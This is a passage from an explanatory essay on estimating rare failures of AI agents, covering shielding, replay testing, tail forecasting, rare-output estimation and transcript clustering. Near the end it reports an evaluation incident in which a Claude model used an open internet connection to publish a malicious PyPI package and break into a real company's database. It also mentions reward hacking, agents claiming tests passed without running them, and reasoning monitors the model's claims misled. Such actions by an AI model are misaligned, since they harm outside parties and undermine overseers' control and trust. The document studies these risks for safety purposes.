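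The auditor often has to estimate the dynamics. Suppose 1,000 trials on a wet bend produce no skid. The best single estimate of the skid probability is zero, and a verifier that uses it will conclude that the car never skids there, even if skids are only rare. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a range for each unknown probability and requires safety for every value in it. The resulting shield is a program that restricts the agent's choices to keep the risk below a set limit. Its guarantee holds with the same confidence as the ranges. In the paper's experiments, earlier shields based on single estimates sometimes exceeded the limit.

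Reed and colleagues' guarantee also depends on assuming a limit on how sharply the unknown dynamics can change from one state to the next, and enough data to train an accurate model of them. An auditor may have to estimate that limit from samples. A cliff edge between two sampled states could violate both assumptions.

Proofs also depend on accurate sensor readings. If the car's sensor reads 5 metres too far, the car can be 76 metres from the barrier when the policy receives a reading of 81. The car then holds its speed, and at the next decision it is 61 metres away and can't stop in time. A verifier can allow for errors up to a stated limit by checking every reading within that limit, but the proof doesn't cover a larger error, such as one caused by dirt on the lens.

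Finally, the auditor has to define what counts as unsafe. In the cruise-control task, the only unsafe event is hitting the vehicle ahead, and that vehicle always drives at a constant speed. The certificate therefore does not cover a driver ahead who brakes suddenly, and a controller that brakes so hard that the car behind hits it would still pass.

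## Do these methods work on language-model agents?

A language-model agent reads a task, writes text and calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, often for hundreds of steps. Developers now train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. Each action is a message or tool call, and the state is the transcript so far plus anything the tools depend on, such as files on a server that the transcript may not show.

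The rule of three and importance weights work for any kind of policy, including language-model agents. The assumptions about the test itself are harder to meet. A simulator can check whether a car has hit a wall, but deciding whether a reply is deceptive takes judgment, and when there are millions of replies, another language model usually does the judging.

If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, and the agent really fails in one reply in a million, the estimated failure rate will be about 100 times too high. If the judge can't detect some kind of harm at all, the estimate for that harm will be zero however many replies it checks.

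### Replaying real conversations

Nobody can write down a formula for what people will ask an agent to do, so Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use real requests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are a random sample, the share of bad replies directly estimates the rate of misbehaviour after release.

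The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold between models, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that once caused trouble, cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. For those kinds, replay was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%. But for the newest model, GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no better overall than assuming no rate would change.

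Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst forecast was for a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. Such differences are a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because the result of a command depends on files and servers that the tester has to imitate.

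Replay is still random testing, so it has the same difficulty with rare failures. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect any new misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of replies. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate takes about 100,000 replies without the misbehaviour. A behaviour just below that threshold would still occur about 30,000 times a day in a service that answers a billion messages daily.

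### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless reply a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability of the harmful reply the query's elicitation probability. It is the f(x) of the earlier sections, with the query as the starting condition. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no harmful reply and still show that a few queries are much riskier than the rest. The forecast uses those few:

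1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least as high as ψ.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints log n − b in the last formula, but the plus sign follows from its own previous line.)

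The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 replies, although the test of 1,000 almost certainly contained no such reply.

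The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest score follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They justify this partly by analogy with the way models improve with more training, so most of the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

In the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and tested four Claude models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of judging whole replies. In another experiment, they gave a model one of 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) and had it answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself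 elsewhere. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten riskiest | Bell curve through all |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
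| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a set risk | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which is large, though 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. The line also underestimated the risk less often, in 34% of cases against 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller test that sampled full replies and searched them for a keyword, the line correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query's probability would exceed one half.

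Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as their tests. Their forecast also comes from a line fitted to ten queries, so it can't account for a kind of failure that none of the ten shares. If one query in 10,000 triggers a failure for an unrelated reason, like the hidden region in the earlier example, a test of 1,000 queries will probably miss it, and so will the forecast.

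Measuring each elicitation probability by brute force takes thousands of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling instead. The method samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights the results, and it matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The tester needs access to the model's weights.

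The estimates also show that one reply per query is weak evidence that a model is safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Rewording a request, even with no intent to attack, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the riskiest of 25 rewordings raised that probability from about one in a million to 19%.

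Similar bends on the track usually carry similar risks, but Angell and colleagues' result suggests that similar requests often don't. A program that groups requests by meaning would put both versions of that request in one cluster, even though testing the safe version would reveal almost nothing about the other.

### Can a tester estimate the risk without finding a failure?

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) comes from the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to estimate such risks from a network's internal workings. The paper illustrates the idea with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that produces one particular output is practically impossible, so a search would give an estimate of zero. Treating the output as random instead gives an estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶.

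A neural network might allow the same kind of reasoning. Suppose an agent causes a catastrophe only when three features inside its network are active together, and each is active in one run in 1,000. In a million runs, the tester would see each feature active about 1,000 times but would almost certainly never see all three active at once. If the features are independent, the tester can still multiply their probabilities to find that all three are active together in about one run in a billion.

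Wu and Hilton tested this on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They measured the probabilities of these events with 4.3 billion runs and chose events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method 65,536 runs.

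Two methods search for inputs that cause the event and apply importance weights. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, doesn't need to find such inputs. It records the network's final activations for n random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² artificial activations would produce the token. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations.

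The search methods were the most accurate, though all three methods beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods like the third because a developer could train a network to lower the estimated risk, including risk from failures nobody has found. Training on inputs found by a search is ordinary adversarial training, which covers only failures similar to those found.

The comparison favoured the search methods in one respect. They often returned zero, but Wu and Hilton corrected every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a real auditor doesn't know those probabilities. They repeated the tests without the correction and added their own method, which moves through activation space in stages, each closer to the rare event, and multiplies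 the stages' probabilities. Their method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. But it did better than the new method under Wu and Hilton's scoring rule,

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. Under this rule a tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4. An auditor looking for catastrophes would probably weigh the two errors in a similar way, and might sensibly prefer a method known to err upwards.

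Assuming independence can also produce very inaccurate estimates. Suppose a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no value in two places and fails only if the two differ. It never fails, but an estimate that treats the two values as independent coin flips puts the failure rate at 50%. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports much better results for simple networks with random weights. Its calculations use no samples and beat sampling by a factor of over 100 in some cases, with a larger advantage for rarer events. These results may not carry over to trained networks, because training creates dependencies that random weights don't have.

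None of these methods is close to auditing an agent yet. As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, the behaviour that worries people involves long stretches of text or actions in the world, not a single token. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples whole replies, giving more of the sampling budget to partial replies that look likely to lead to the rare event, but it describes the field as still at an early stage.

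*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are to give extremely long replies that waste computing power. The method needs only the models' replies and works with as few as 200 queries. However, its prompts are strings of tokens picked by a mathematical rule, and a different rule gives substantially different probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use. The estimates are better suited to comparing two models on the same artificial prompts.

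### Do clusters of transcripts surface rare harm?

A company with millions of transcripts can't read them all, so several teams have built tools that group them. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes something close to an SAMDP. The method clusters an agent's actions and the results the agent sees into states, then turns each task into a graph of the moves between those states. A program can then learn to tell successful paths from failed ones.

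*Divergent Paths* collects in one extra state all the steps that its clustering method, HDBSCAN, doesn't assign to any dense group. A rare dangerous step would probably end up there, along with harmless oddities. But the extra state is an obvious place for an auditor to start reading, so this may still be better than K-means, which would force the step into an ordinary cluster.

*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its models, groups summaries of conversations with K-means and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. To protect privacy, it also removes clusters below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 chats as an example of that minimum. With that setting, Clio would remove a harmful pattern that appears in 40 of a million conversations, even if the clustering separated it perfectly.

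Human selection can also filter out rare failures. *TraceDance* (2026) used language models to find undesirable behaviour in 20,000 sessions of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. It grouped the findings into families and kept 28 that recurred, such as claiming that software tests had passed without running them. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has only about a 2% chance of appearing more than once in 20,000, so it would hardly ever count as recurring.

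*Hodoscope* (2026) comes closer to a search for unknown problems. It draws a map of what agents did and highlights places where one group of runs, such as those of a new model, is much denser than another. Reviewers who follow the map need to read less to find misbehaviour than if they sampled runs at random. According to the paper, misbehaviour in very few runs may form no visible cluster, and the signal weakens if all the groups misbehave equally often. The evidence so far suggests that these tools are good at finding harm that is common in at least one group, but may well obscure harm that occurs in a handful of runs.

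### A test condition that nobody had planned

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case and examined the first three in depth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

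Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. When it later rebuilt such a situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. This fits the definition of a rare catastrophic state, since the agent almost never encountered the condition but usually failed when it did. A forecast from ordinary queries would have missed it, and so would a replay of user conversations, because no user had put the model in that position.

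Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same two problems in earlier models: interpreting evidence in a way that justified carrying on, and taking reckless steps to finish a task. As with the failure predictors, earlier versions gave some indication of how a later one would fail, but not under what conditions or how severely.

The assessment also shows how much an agent's history matters. Anthropic showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A graph that groups steps by the latest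 message or tool result would separate steps right after a reminder from later ones, but it would not record that the later steps had followed a reminder.

Finding the incidents was hard even after Anthropic knew what to look for. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for concrete signs of a connection, such as public internet addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and this search found the same four incidents but no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random sample of a million transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of containing even one of those runs. A simple written condition worked here because the incidents left a recognisable trace in the transcripts.

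The transcripts were also hard to judge. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic has added a test with a misconfigured exercise of this kind and expects that other gaps remain. In its reconstruction, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still behaved harmfully about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how often they would behave this way on a real system.
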